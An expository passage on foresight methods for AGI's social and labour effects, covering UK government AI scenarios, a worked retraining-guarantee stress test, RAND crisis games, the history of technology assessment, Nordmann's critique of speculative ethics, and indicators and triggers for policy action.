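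None of the scenarios combines high capability with low adoption. Every scenario that scores 3 or more for capability scores 4 or 5 for adoption, because officials generally assumed that better AI gets used more. They acknowledge that laws, habits or costs could keep adoption low even if AI were very capable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect roughly that future, so anyone using the set should probably write a sixth scenario to cover it.

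The scenarios also leave out any response by the UK government, so that departments can add their own policies and see what changes. This makes sense as a method, but it means that the recession-level unemployment in Transformation Economy is what officials imagine happening if ministers do nothing about it. Other governments are busy throughout. In Take-Off the United States merges its leading AI companies into a public-private partnership and China nationalises its whole AI sector, while Britain apparently looks on. (The rule slips once. In Augmented Growth the Five Eyes countries have agreed on safety standards, and the UK is one of the five.)

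### A retraining guarantee in five futures

The officials call trying a policy in every scenario "stress testing". Their guidance is to work out what would help or hinder the policy in each scenario, who would gain or lose, and what to change now as a result.

Suppose the UK guaranteed a year of training to anyone who loses a job, at £20,000 per person for fees and living expenses. Both the policy and its cost are invented. The middle column below comes from the scenarios, and the right-hand column gives what they seem to imply for the policy.

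| | What displaced workers face | How the guarantee does |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow Burn** | Losses mainly in junior roles, especially in software, customer service and accountancy. People who change career often take large pay cuts | Works. Few people need it, and most sectors are still hiring |
| **Open Frontier** | Layoffs in technology, finance and professional services reach some middle managers. Most find other work for less money | Works under strain, because several sectors shed staff together |
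| **Augmented Growth** | Routine roles disappear, but many new ones appear in overseeing AI and fitting it into businesses | Works best. Employers want people faster than they can find them |
| **Transformation Economy** | Large, sudden layoffs from 2029. Only half of those replaced find new work | Mostly fails. Far more people finish courses than there are vacancies |
| **Take-Off** | The same, while robots learn complex physical jobs in many industries | Fails. A trade could shrink while people are still training for it |

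If 200,000 people claim the training guarantee in the Slow Burn scenario and 2 million do in Transformation Economy, the bill rises from £4 billion to £40 billion, just as income tax receipts fall. If half of the 2 million find work, the guarantee costs £40,000 per job. That figure credits the training with every job, though it is responsible for far fewer. If employers have a million vacancies, training 2 million people mostly changes who fills them. Training raises employment only where a job would otherwise have stayed empty for lack of a qualified worker, such as an electrician.

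Some of the policy's faults appear in nearly every scenario. A young person who has never been hired would get nothing, because she has not lost a job. Yet junior posts suffer much of the damage in four of the five scenarios, and entry-level recruitment collapses in many sectors in two of those. Opening the guarantee to school leavers and graduates looks worthwhile in almost any case. Pay cuts are also common in four of the five, and a year at college does not make up for a salary that has dropped by a third, though a temporary wage top-up might. Courses in routine programming would be a poor choice in all five, although governments tend to fund such courses when they worry about technology.

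The guarantee fails in the last two scenarios because there are too few jobs, and better teaching would not help. The law could allow for this by turning the training allowance into longer-term income support if vacancies fell far enough. In the missing scenario, where AI is very capable but adoption is slow, the original guarantee would work fairly well because the same number of job losses would be spread over many more years.

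A fair criticism of this test is that its results follow from its assumptions. Officials chose the figure of one half in Transformation Economy, and nobody has observed it. But the exercise still shows that the policy depends on the number of vacancies, which a minister can monitor.

Government Office for Science guidance suggests two other exercises. In backcasting, officials pick the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead to it. In the other, they introduce a shock, such as the failure of a policy that everyone expected to work. An obvious shock for the guarantee would be colleges being unable to hire enough teachers.

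The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for the health system. It assumed that AI would be very capable, used only the last three scenarios, and interviewed clinicians, regulators and people from AI companies about whether the results were credible. Focusing on the harder cases is reasonable, but dropping both slow scenarios means that the department's plans now depend on a forecast that progress will not be slow, and no one estimated how likely that is.

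### How the first set aged

By 2026, parts of several of the 2023 scenarios had come true. AI Wild West was about powerful open models, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released one trained for a fraction of what Western rivals spent. China has since taken the lead in models that anyone can download. AI Disappoints proved less accurate, as the length of the software tasks that AI could complete grew from minutes to hours. Its successor, Slow Burn, includes slower progress but no longer outright disappointment. AI Disrupts the Workforce has not yet come true. Hiring has slowed more in entry-level jobs and in those most exposed to AI, but there is little firm evidence that AI is the cause.

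Officials had warned that the real future would mix elements of all the scenarios. That prediction is hard to get wrong, so it is weak evidence for the method. A tougher test is whether the whole set missed anything important, and the officials' own revisions suggest it did. The 2023 set had no scenario like Augmented Growth, which officials later added to balance the risks with opportunities. To make room, they merged two of the old scenarios, both about AI that pursues goals nobody intended. One of these, AI on a Knife Edge, had scored 4 out of 5 for safety, which seems generous given its subject, while its replacement, Take-Off, scores 1.

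The officials also had to rethink which outcomes go together. AI Wild West combined open models with continued progress and scored 3 for capability. Its successor, Open Frontier, scores 1 because the officials now associate a free-for-all in open models with a slowdown. Both combinations are plausible, which suggests that the experts who chose the original five scenarios could easily have chosen others.

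Parts of the new set already look dated. In the two slow scenarios, AI in 2030 still struggles to produce novel insights, and only the faster scenarios include mathematics among the fields where AI far outperforms experts. Yet only five months after the scenarios were published, a mathematician used an AI model to produce the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams reported. The slow scenarios remain useful for thinking about jobs, since negotiating a contract or running a ward is very different from proving a theorem. But planners would do better to read them as futures in which organisations find AI hard to use, and to ignore what they imply about its intellectual limits.

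### A set built for other worries

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used a similar technique and reached quite different futures. CFG started with 25 parameters and kept nine, each a yes-or-no question about what happens by the end of the story, which gives 512 combinations. Researchers removed those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, again by looking at pairs and triplets, and grouped the rest by resemblance. For instance, they ruled out combinations in which the United States and China enter an arms race but AI does not speed up AI research, because they thought governments would not see enough at stake.

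CFG's *The future of AI* sorts its five scenarios by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or many control advanced AI. Each scenario has two endings. In Plateau, progress is stalling by 2027, and a fictional company bets on one last enormous training run. In one ending, the run disappoints, AI shares crash, and people get on with using cheap, modest tools. In the other, the run succeeds, and an open-model rival soon matches the result. Hackers then remove the rival's safeguards, and automated attacks overwhelm shops, logistics firms and town halls.

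CFG considered including job losses among its nine parameters but left them out because it saw them as a consequence of other things, mainly how well AI can act on its own. UK officials gave jobs a separate score, which makes their set more useful for designing the retraining guarantee. CFG's set is more useful for drafting a treaty because its parameters include a binding international safety agreement. CFG also defines its parameters more tightly. Such an agreement counts only if at least 20 countries or regions join, including the United States, the EU and China, so people will be able to check in 2030 whether it happened. It will be much harder to judge whether global cooperation was a 2 or a 3 on the UK scale.

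CFG left out futures in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. This is a sensible way to choose scenarios for planning, but it means that the number of grim scenarios in a set doesn't show how likely a grim future is.

### Two hours in a crisis

In a crisis game, people play through a scenario. RAND has run hundreds of its "Day After AGI" games, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. Rich Girven, one of the researchers, describes an earlier stage, when the team had run 52 games using nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. Each game lasts two hours, so they averaged about 13 players.

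Most of the games concern national security. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) explain in *Infinite Potential* that each scenario must be both an acute crisis and a signpost on the way to a world transformed by AI. One facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and asks the other participants what the crisis means and what to do. In another report in the *Infinite Potential* series, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues describe a game about rogue AI in which the players form a committee of the National Security Council and recommend a US response.

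In the Two Moonshots scenario, China announces that it will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months, while an American company says it has already reached AGI and wants the government's help immediately. The researchers ran this game six times. Players wanted a credible way to verify the company's claim, an established way of dealing with AI companies, faster threat analysis, and procedures that work in days. Their advice also depended on what they took AGI to mean, so disagreement over the definition made it harder to reach a decision within two hours.

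In an invented example of an economic game, the facilitator announces that unemployment claims from office workers have doubled in three months and that two large insurers plan to replace most of their staff. The player acting as labour secretary proposes emergency payments within two weeks. A participant who used to run a state benefits office says the software would need six months. The treasury player asks who has the authority to spend the money, and two people give different answers. The facilitator then adds that a third insurer has followed and that a crowd has gathered outside its headquarters.

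A crisis game in which insurers lay off their staff might reveal that payments take six months and that two senior people disagree about who can authorise them. Participants can check both findings the next morning, and both are true whether or not AGI arrives. The game does not show whether insurers will lay off their staff.

### What players feared in 26 games

In November 2026, *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) drew together 26 games that RAND had run between April 2025 and May 2026. The games used two scenarios, "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society", and the players came from government, business and civil society. In the second scenario, players acted as business and civil society leaders facing problems caused by AI, according to a summary on a discussion website (Society Speaks, *Infinite Potential*, 2026). RAND funded the work itself.

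In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could put whole categories of workers out of work much faster than the safety net could cope. Sytsma concludes that the disruption could outpace every tool the US government now has. Players had to think through a period in which economic stability, technical control of AI and public acceptance of institutions might all break down, and identify the capabilities and ready-made plans a government would need to get through it. They focused on those that would take too long to develop during a crisis.

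"Nearly every game" indicates strong agreement among informed people about what worries them, but it is much weaker evidence about AGI. The scenarios modelled an economic disruption caused by advanced AI, so the players were bound to spend their two hours on one. The 26 groups also reacted to the same briefing, so they are not 26 independent sources. By the formula used earlier for commissions that share members, 26 groups whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure) are equivalent to about 1.24 independent ones, and 260 groups would be equivalent to barely more.

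The games seem most informative where players found something missing. For example, the warning that displacement could overwhelm unemployment insurance depends on how quickly AGI would displace people and how many claims the present system can handle. Crisis games are worse than forecasting panels at predicting the speed of displacement, because nobody records probabilities or scores the predictions. They are more useful for judging the system's present capacity, since the players may well include someone who has run it.

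Games have purposes other than prediction. *What Extraordinary Games Are Actually About*, from CNA, an American research organisation that designs them, lists uses such as finding new questions, combining what participants know and letting people learn from mistakes safely, but does not list prediction. One listed use, producing "data about challenges that don't yet exist", is overstated, since the data are about the players. Girven likewise gives the aim as preparedness. But he also calls the accumulated games a growing empirical base on how people reason about AGI, which is fair only if readers remember that the players are volunteers who take part for two hours and have no real jobs at risk.

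### Do scenarios and games improve decisions?

A scenario's detail makes it useful and also makes it misleading. Suppose a scenario has six main features, each with even odds and independent of the others. The chance of all six is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 = \tfrac{1}{64}$$

or about 1.6 per cent, and each added detail, such as a market correction in 2028, lowers it further. Readers tend to feel the reverse, because a story with dates and causes is easier to picture.

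In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes having specialists work through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. Many came away with probabilities that added up to more than 100 per cent, even though only one of the possible outcomes could happen. Imagining each future in detail had made all of them seem likelier. This is a good reason to keep scenarios away from anyone about to make a forecast, or at least to ask for the forecast first.

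The evidence on choosing between plans is more encouraging. In field experiments published in 2015, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues asked transport experts to judge long-range investments before and after using scenarios. The experts judged an investment more favourably if it suited the scenario they had just used and less favourably if it didn't. Working through several scenarios did not reliably make them less confident, but it tended to move them towards more flexible investments. For the retraining guarantee, that would mean preferring short contracts with many colleges to one large new campus. The experiments don't show whether flexible plans turn out better, and finding out would take decades.

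Role-play has been surprisingly good at predicting what people in a conflict will decide. In a study published in 2005, Kesten Green, who studies forecasting methods, gave people descriptions of eight real but disguised conflicts and asked how each had ended. Students who acted out the conflicts were right 62 per cent of the time. Game theorists did much worse, and no better than students who just thought about it. This is the strongest evidence in favour of crisis games, but those conflicts had a few known parties and a short list of possible endings. A stand-off between the White House and an AI company might be similar, but the economic effects of AGI are not, because they depend on millions of employers and customers who are not taking part in the game.

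All of this research concerns subjects other than AI. For AI, the evidence so far mostly shows that people use the methods. UK officials report regular demand for their scenarios from across government, and the health department's published example explains how it did its analysis but doesn't name a policy that changed. The effects of these methods are hard to assess partly because, as CFG notes, foresight about technology has no standard framework, so two exercises are rarely similar enough to compare. Games can also sway the people who run them. Facilitators of another AI strategy game have said that years of watching players race one another made them more afraid that a real race would end in war, although they were watching a game with rules that someone had written.

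The best test of a crisis game would be whether officials who had played it handled a real disruption better than officials who had not, but that has to wait for a disruption. A department could run a smaller test now. Before a game, it could write down how quickly it thinks it can pay a million new claimants and who would have to approve the money. Afterwards it could count its wrong answers, and a year later it could count how many of the problems it had fixed.

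## Assessing ethical and social consequences in advance

Scenarios and crisis games mostly take a technology as given and test how a government would cope with it. An older line of research is about whether people can foresee a technology's effects early enough to change the technology. It developed in the 1960s in response to concerns such as pollution and supersonic aircraft. Its central problem is the Collingridge dilemma mentioned earlier, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

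David Collingridge wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the harms are clear, businesses, laws and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

### Does the dilemma hold for AGI?

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI thinks something like this dilemma applies to AI. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports the panel's warning that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI policy, suggests that the dilemma is perhaps more apparent in AI than anywhere else.

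Nobody has seen the effects of AGI, but AI is developed in successive versions, and people already use the weaker ones. Some translators have lost work, and some programmers now approve code they barely read. Institutions therefore have more warning than they get with most technologies. These early effects could mislead them, though, because an economy that still needs people for some tasks may behave very differently from one that doesn't.

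*Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, lists Collingridge's warning signs that a technology will be hard to control: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Frontier AI has at least the last three. Collingridge also thought that competition makes a technology harder to steer, because once rival firms or countries all imagine the same future, they compete to get there sooner and stop looking for alternatives. The American and Chinese AI companies seem to fit this description.

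Yet a company can withdraw a model within hours, as Anthropic did in mid-2026, though it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded or rehire staff whom a customer has dismissed because of a model. So the dilemma applies less to AI models than to what people build around them.

### Making mistakes cheap

*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out of the dilemma. One is to keep regulation flexible enough to follow the evidence. The other is to work out, as early as possible, which futures a technology might lead to. Collingridge preferred flexibility, and he wanted it in the technology as well as in the rules. He doubted that anyone could foresee much, so he looked for decisions that people could afford to get wrong. He called the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision its *control cost*. Roughly,

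$$\text{loss from a mistake} = h\,(t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{fix}}) + c$$

where $h$ is the harm per month, the two times are in months and $c$ is the control cost.

Suppose that two benefits agencies start using AI to assess claims, and that in both, the software wrongly rejects people at a cost of £1 million a month (all figures are invented). Both agencies take six months to notice. The first has kept enough experienced staff to switch back within a month for £0.5 million, so its mistake costs £7.5 million. The second dismissed its assessors and needs 18 months and £10 million to replace them, for a total of £34 million. If keeping the spare staff costs £4 million, the first agency can work out, without forecasting AGI, that its caution is worthwhile as long as the chance of such a fault is above about 15 per cent.

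Collingridge went further, arguing that people should avoid any decision they cannot take in small steps. Applied literally, this rule would forbid building any AI system that its developers might be unable to switch off. Some readers will think it a good rule, but it demands much more than employing a few assessors.

Collingridge wanted the people a technology affects to have a say, but Genus and Stirling point out that he never explained how to identify them or how to make anyone listen to them. Several institutions have tried to do both.

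### An office for Congress

The first attempts relied on experts, who forecast a technology's likely effects and weighed the costs against the benefits. *Responsibility through Anticipation?* (Urueña, 2022) describes how this practice, called technology assessment, began in the mid-1960s as a supposedly objective and value-free service to policymakers.

The US Congress created its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972. Congressional committees requested studies, and a board of senators and representatives, split evenly between the parties, decided whether to approve them. Staff then recruited an advisory panel of experts and interested groups, commissioned research and sent drafts out for review. The final report described several policies and their probable effects but did not recommend one. In 1983, the office reviewed the research on lie detectors and found little evidence that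 they worked for screening employees. In 1988, Congress barred most private employers from using them. The OTA produced about 750 studies, including one on office automation in 1985.

Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Republicans had just won both chambers on a promise to shrink government, and closing the office, which cost about $20 million a year, let Congress cut its own budget. Members had also complained that studies took too long. Many took a year or two, so the vote they were meant to inform could be over before they were finished. With AGI, that delay would matter even more for a study of a particular model, but a study of the unemployment insurance system would still be useful when it was finished.

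European parliaments set up similar offices in the 1980s and 1990s, and most of them survive. The Dutch one helped to develop constructive technology assessment, which involves users and critics while engineers are still designing the product. The Danish Board of Technology put panels of ordinary citizens in charge of questioning experts. After its 1987 panel on gene technology, the Danish parliament excluded research on genetically modified animals from its first national biotechnology programme. The board lost its public funding after 2011 and carried on as a private foundation. No one has shown that either closure followed from bad work, but such offices depend on politicians wanting their advice.

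### A share of the genome budget

The Human Genome Project was a publicly funded effort to read all human DNA. From 1990 it set aside 3 per cent, and later 5 per cent, of its budget at the US National Institutes of Health for research on ethical, legal and social implications. Lawyers, philosophers and social scientists applied for grants just as biologists did. They studied, among other things, whether insurers and employers would use genetic tests to reject people.

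Researchers on the programme helped to define the problem of genetic discrimination, and in 2008 Congress passed a law that stops health insurers and employers from practising it. The law came 18 years after the programme began, and it does not cover life insurance. The programme has continued since the genome project finished in 2003. Critics thought that it produced many papers but had little influence on the science. Genus and Stirling describe later efforts to make up for its limits by involving the public more actively.

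Governments can't simply copy the genome project's arrangement for AGI. Taxpayers funded that project, so its managers could decide how to spend 5 per cent of the money. Private companies pay for most frontier AI, so a government that wanted a share of their budgets would have to impose a tax or a licence condition.

### Inside the laboratory

In the early 2000s David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz proposed building assessment into research, while scientists were still making choices. Guston's later version, *anticipatory governance*, combines exploring several plausible futures, talking with the public, and placing social scientists alongside laboratory scientists. The US National Science Foundation funded a centre at Arizona State University to try it on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules. In 2008 the centre and its partners brought together 74 citizens at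 six sites to discuss technologies for enhancing human abilities.

The funding ended after about a decade. The centre trained many researchers, but it is hard to name a nanotechnology product that it changed. Its sponsors also had mixed motives. Urueña describes institutions that feared a public backlash like the one against genomics, and quotes the Dutch scholar Arie Rip's term "nanophobia-phobia" for this fear of other people's fear.

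Under *responsible innovation*, a framework that Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set out in 2013, researchers and their funders should explore what might go wrong, listen to outsiders, examine their own motives and assumptions, and be willing to change course. Changing course is the hardest of these, but the three could cite a British project called SPICE as an example. Its scientists planned to send a balloon up one kilometre on a hose and spray water from it, as a step towards cooling the planet by putting particles in the upper atmosphere. The spray was harmless, but before the test could go ahead, the project had to satisfy an independent panel on five points, including how the technology might be used later and what the public thought of it. The panel asked for more work on public views, and the funders postponed the test. The scientists cancelled it in 2012, partly because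 some people involved in the project had an interest in a patent on related technology.

The SPICE project is unusually clear evidence that such a process can change what researchers do. But a public funder controlled the money, and no rival was about to launch its own balloon. An AI company that paused for a similar review would fall behind its competitors. Delay also has drawbacks for everyone else. *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation*, an essay on the science blog Soft Machines, argues that failing to innovate can be irresponsible.

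The European Union made responsible innovation a theme of its 2014–2020 research programme but gave it much less prominence afterwards. Genus and Stirling complain that officials tended to treat innovation as good in itself, so "responsible" came to mean developing a chosen technology carefully and seldom asking whether to choose another. Macnaghten (2020), in *The Making of Responsible Innovation*, calls the democratic shaping of technology an unfinished project at best.

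### Values that move

All these methods use people's current values to assess a new technology, which may itself change those values. When the contraceptive pill appeared, people judged it by the sexual morals of the day, which it then helped to change. Someone in 1960 who correctly predicted its medical effects could still have been badly wrong about how her grandchildren would feel about it.

*Techno-moral scenarios* are stories about how a new technology might change moral beliefs and practices. Marianne Boenink and two colleagues published a method for writing them in 2010, with an example about medical experiments on people. The writer first describes current moral beliefs and practices, then introduces the technology and works out what arguments it would provoke, based on the patterns of past arguments. Finally, the writer decides how each dispute might plausibly end, and the next round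 starts from there. Boenink says the aim is to show how open the future is, not to predict it. These stories can certainly unsettle a reader's assumptions, but it is much less clear whether one has ever changed a law or a research programme.

Citizens' assemblies let people argue about values directly. Organisers invite people at random and choose a group that resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and region. Members spend several weekends hearing from experts and campaigners, discuss the question in small groups, and vote on recommendations. In 2016 and 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a judge considered abortion, which politicians had avoided for years. Sixty-four per cent of the members who voted supported access to abortion without restriction as to reasons, at least early in pregnancy. In a 2018 referendum, 66 per cent of voters chose to remove the constitutional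 ban.

That assembly ended because it had finished its job. Its advice also had a clearer route to being acted on than that of most assemblies, because only a referendum could change the constitution. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate unfiltered, but he and parliament weakened or dropped many of them.

In 2024, Belgium assembled 60 randomly chosen citizens to discuss AI. Such an assembly seems much better suited to discussing what people owe each other if work becomes scarce than to judging when that will happen. Members of Ireland's assembly on abortion knew what they were voting on because they could look at the results in countries where it was already legal, but an assembly on AGI would have no such examples to study.

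### When "if" becomes "then"

All this takes time and attention, and Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, argued that ethicists were wasting theirs by debating future nanotechnology, especially its use to give humans new powers. He noticed that they tended to derive duties from mere possibilities. For example, they would argue that if science could extend life indefinitely, then anyone who objected to the research was letting people die. Someone who argues this way starts by acknowledging that the technology may never exist, but then draws a conclusion as though it will.

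The evidence for the "if", the assumption that a technology would arrive, was often a graph of past progress. Nordmann quotes the minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words by concentrating. The devices had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 about four years later, and according to the minutes, they might match natural speech by 2020 if they kept improving at about this rate. Nordmann contrasts this with global warming, where people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for remedies.

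He also thought that asking "what will the future bring?" gives ethics no sound basis for judgment. We would have to judge future people either by an unchanging human nature, which he did not believe in, or by our own preferences, which they may not share. He preferred to ask why anyone today should accept a particular promise about the future. That question gives critics a sound basis for judgment, but it also makes it easy to overlook harms that fall outside any such promise.

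The editors of a book on the subject had said that even remote possibilities merit thought, because raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being unprepared. (The fourth premise of the case for preparing early is nearly the same.) In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) replied that this leaves out the other questions ethicists could have worked on. While philosophers worried about implants that read thoughts, few looked at deep-brain stimulation, which already helped people with Parkinson's disease and could also change their moods and personalities. Nordmann and Rip also noted that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical debate, since the debate made their predictions look more credible.

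In an early reply to Nordmann, *Ethics, speculation, and values* (2008), Rebecca Roache argued that confining ethics to likely or current issues would leave scientific progress without guidance and rule out some of the most important ethical work. She called speculation a red herring and said that people should concentrate on whatever would do the most to promote what is valuable. That is fair, but comparing a remote question with a present one on those terms requires estimating how likely the remote one is to arise, and Nordmann's complaint was that ethicists made such estimates badly.

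Urueña's paper arguably answers the objection more directly. Urueña separates four uses of the future: predicting it, planning for a chosen goal, exploring alternatives, and examining other people's visions to see how plausible and desirable they are. Nordmann's criticisms weaken the case for prediction most. They are practically an argument for the last use, because someone has to take the visions seriously enough to find out what is wrong with them.

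### Nordmann's test in 2026

Some of Nordmann's examples have held up better than others. In 2023 two American teams reported brain implants that turned paralysed people's attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. The workshop's graph was therefore too optimistic, but not absurdly so. Because the implants decode signals for moving the mouth and throat, Nordmann's doubts about reading thoughts still look reasonable.

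Nordmann also criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom for arguing that, since nobody could be sure human-level AI would not exist by 2050, people should consider the possibility that it would, a prospect Nordmann called incredible. Experts on the panel described earlier have since given a median date of 2050 for a comparable milestone, assuming it comes this century. Nordmann may still have been right about the reasoning, because Bostrom went from "not impossible" to "worth preparing for" without offering evidence, and most of the evidence has appeared since.

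How far the objection applies now depends on which "if" someone has in mind.

| The "if" | Support for it in late 2026 | Does the objection apply? |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over much routine office work | It has begun in translation and copywriting, and programmers' work has changed | Very little |
| AGI arrives within a few years | Rapid progress, and informed forecasts that differ by some twenty years | Partly. It is a reason to check the claims, not to ignore them |
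| AI systems turn out to be conscious | No agreed way to tell | Largely, unless the preparation is cheap |

*The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which compares how ready countries are for conscious AI, shows how the Collingridge dilemma can encourage the mistake Nordmann described. It argues that waiting for proof of AI consciousness is the kind of delay the dilemma warns against. But that reasoning could justify preparing for anything, because a lack of evidence becomes a reason to start. The index is easy to defend because assessing readiness costs little, but a costly law would need a better argument.

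At least one researcher disagrees with Nordmann about whether speculation gets too much attention. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, helped to organise a workshop on life after AGI in July 2025. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, he says that speculation by experts is "undersupplied" and that there is still basically no plan, whereas Nordmann and Rip had found an oversupply in nanoethics. Yet Duvenaud also wished that the organisers had pressed speakers for more precise hypotheses, which is close to the "reality checks" that Nordmann and Rip wanted. In one pair of talks that came close to this, a political scientist argued that competition over technology can push states to cut protections for their own citizens, and the next speaker used a mathematical model to show that those protections can survive when only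 two states compete.

### What Europe's advisers recommended

On 16 November 2026, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, issued a joint statement on AI with the Commission's chief scientific advisers. The Commission called the joint statement an unusual step, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026). The statement appears in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*.

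The advisers ask what is different about AI, whether existing safeguards are enough, and how fast development should go. They answer that AI is exceptional in its speed and in how much of life it affects, which puts them at odds with those who regard it as a normal technology, and that traditional guard rails no longer suffice. They make four recommendations:

- Keep existing EU law strong, including the AI Act, and enforce it despite outside pressure.
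- Match the pace to the danger. Low-risk uses can move faster, while uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse need stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards.
- Build Europe's own capacity to evaluate AI, independent of the companies and foreign actors that develop it.
- Maintain a safety system that keeps learning, through monitoring, incident reports, the study of near misses and international cooperation.

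The most useful part of the statement may be Collingridge's test of whether something is "hard to reverse", but it is unclear who would apply it. The AI Act classifies software that screens job applicants as high-risk. An employer's decision to stop hiring people altogether falls outside that category, although it may be harder to undo.

The advisers want to leave room for innovation while protecting security, fundamental rights, democratic accountability and human agency. They give the most weight to safety and security, which they call "absolute prerequisites". They also ask for a proportionate, risk-based approach, which normally means accepting some danger in return for some benefit. This is hard to reconcile with treating safety and security as absolute, and regulators would have to decide which principle takes priority.

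DG Humana, a Texas nonprofit, asks whose agency the advisers mean. It imagines a housing office clerk who oversees a tool that ranks applicants. She may change any placement, but she has forty minutes for two hundred names, or twelve seconds each, and she can't see what the ranking left out. The applicant has no part in the process, yet it formally counts as human oversight. An official drafting rules from the statement could reasonably start with how much time a reviewer has for each case.

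The ethics group called for wide public deliberation in its previous major statement on AI, in 2018, according to TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). None of the four recommendations in 2026 is about public deliberation.

### Losing work as a source of purpose and standing

The loss of paid work is hard to assess with these methods because income support could replace the wages and still leave people worse off. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time but did less with it, even borrowing fewer library books. Jahoda later concluded that a job gives people five things besides money: a structure to the day, contact with others, a shared purpose, status, and regular activity.

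An experiment published in 2022 by Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues separated the effect of income from the other effects of work on well-being. Among 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, one group received paid work, another received the same amount in cash without working, and a control group received neither. Work improved psychological well-being substantially more than cash did, and 66 per cent of the workers were willing to continue for a time without pay.

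Other evidence suggests that much of the harm comes from what people think of the jobless. Clemens Hetschko and colleagues found in German data that long-term unemployed people became markedly happier on reaching retirement, although their days hardly changed. They had moved from a group that is expected to work to one that is not. In Britain, Andrew Clark found that unemployment hurts people, especially men, less when more of those around them are also unemployed.

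If AGI put most people out of work, the stigma might therefore fade, leaving the loss of structure, company and purpose. Few refugees in the camps had regular paid work, so being without it can't have set anyone apart, yet a job still helped them a great deal. This suggests that those other losses matter a lot. But camps are very unlike rich countries, and nobody has observed a prosperous society in which hardly anyone needs to work.

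| Method | What it could add | Where it would struggle |
|---|---|---|
| Technology assessment | Estimates of who would lose work, and a set of options such as shorter hours or public jobs | Status and purpose are difficult to count |
| Ethics research with its own budget | More experiments like the one in Bangladesh | Nobody has to act on the results |
| Responsible innovation | Pressure on developers to build tools that assist workers instead of replacing them | A competitor can sell the replacement |
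| Techno-moral scenarios | An account of how respect might come to depend on something other than a job | Several incompatible stories will look plausible |
| Citizens' assembly | What people would want in place of a job, and what they think they owe each other | Members would be judging a life they have not lived |

The experiments seem the most valuable of these at present, because their results can be used to correct the others. An assembly unaware of the refugee study might well assume that a large enough payment would solve the problem.

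Two findings can inform what to try next. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues followed about 70,000 people in Britain and found that moving from unemployment into a job of eight hours a week or less cut the risk of mental health problems by about 30 per cent, with little sign that longer hours did more good. If AGI leaves some work for people, sharing it so that each person works a few hours a week might preserve much of its value. In 2020 the municipality that includes Marienthal began offering a job to every long-term unemployed resident. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that those who took part gained structure, company, recognition and a sense of shared purpose as well as income.

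That involved a few dozen people whose neighbours could see that their work was useful. We don't know whether the same jobs would give anyone a purpose if everybody knew that a machine could do them better. A town could learn something about this now by comparing jobs that really need a person with jobs that exist for the worker's sake. The trial would be worth running even if AGI never came, because most towns already have long-term unemployed people, so Nordmann could hardly object to it.

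## Early signs and the triggers for action

A town can start a small jobs trial without knowing whether AGI is coming, but a government needs a stronger reason to retrain a hundred thousand people. Even if its experts never agree on how likely AGI is, they can agree on what evidence would justify starting. An *indicator* is a regularly measured quantity that shows which future is arriving, such as the number of graduates firms hire each month. A *trigger* is a value of that indicator, agreed in advance, at which a specific action begins.

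Economists already have a well-known trigger for responding to recessions. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending households money once the three-month average of the unemployment rate had risen half a percentage point above its low for the past year. Her rule would have detected every American recession since 1970 within months of its start. It also signalled one in the summer of 2024, but no recession followed.

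### What one signal is worth

Suppose that serious displacement of workers has a 14 per cent chance of happening. (That is the probability economists gave to rapid AI progress by 2030, borrowed here as a stand-in.) Suppose also that an indicator gives a signal in 80 per cent of the cases where displacement is coming and a false alarm in 10 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 140 include serious displacement, and the indicator catches 112 of them. It also gives a false alarm in 86 of the remaining 860. The chance that a signal is real is therefore

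$$\frac{112}{112+86} \approx 57\%$$

One signal quadruples the probability and is still wrong 43 per cent of the time. Whether 57 per cent is enough depends on the action. With $L$ for the loss from acting when no displacement comes and $G$ for the gain from acting when it does, the threshold probability from the unemployment insurance example becomes

$$\frac{L}{L+G}$$

The figures in this example are invented. Hiring extra benefits staff on one-year contracts might waste £0.2 billion or gain £1 billion, so it needs a probability of only 17 per cent. Permanently closing half the country's accountancy courses might lose £5 billion or gain £3 billion, so it needs 63 per cent. After one signal, the government should hire the staff and leave the courses open. Reversible actions usually have a low threshold because the government can stop them if it turns out to be wrong.

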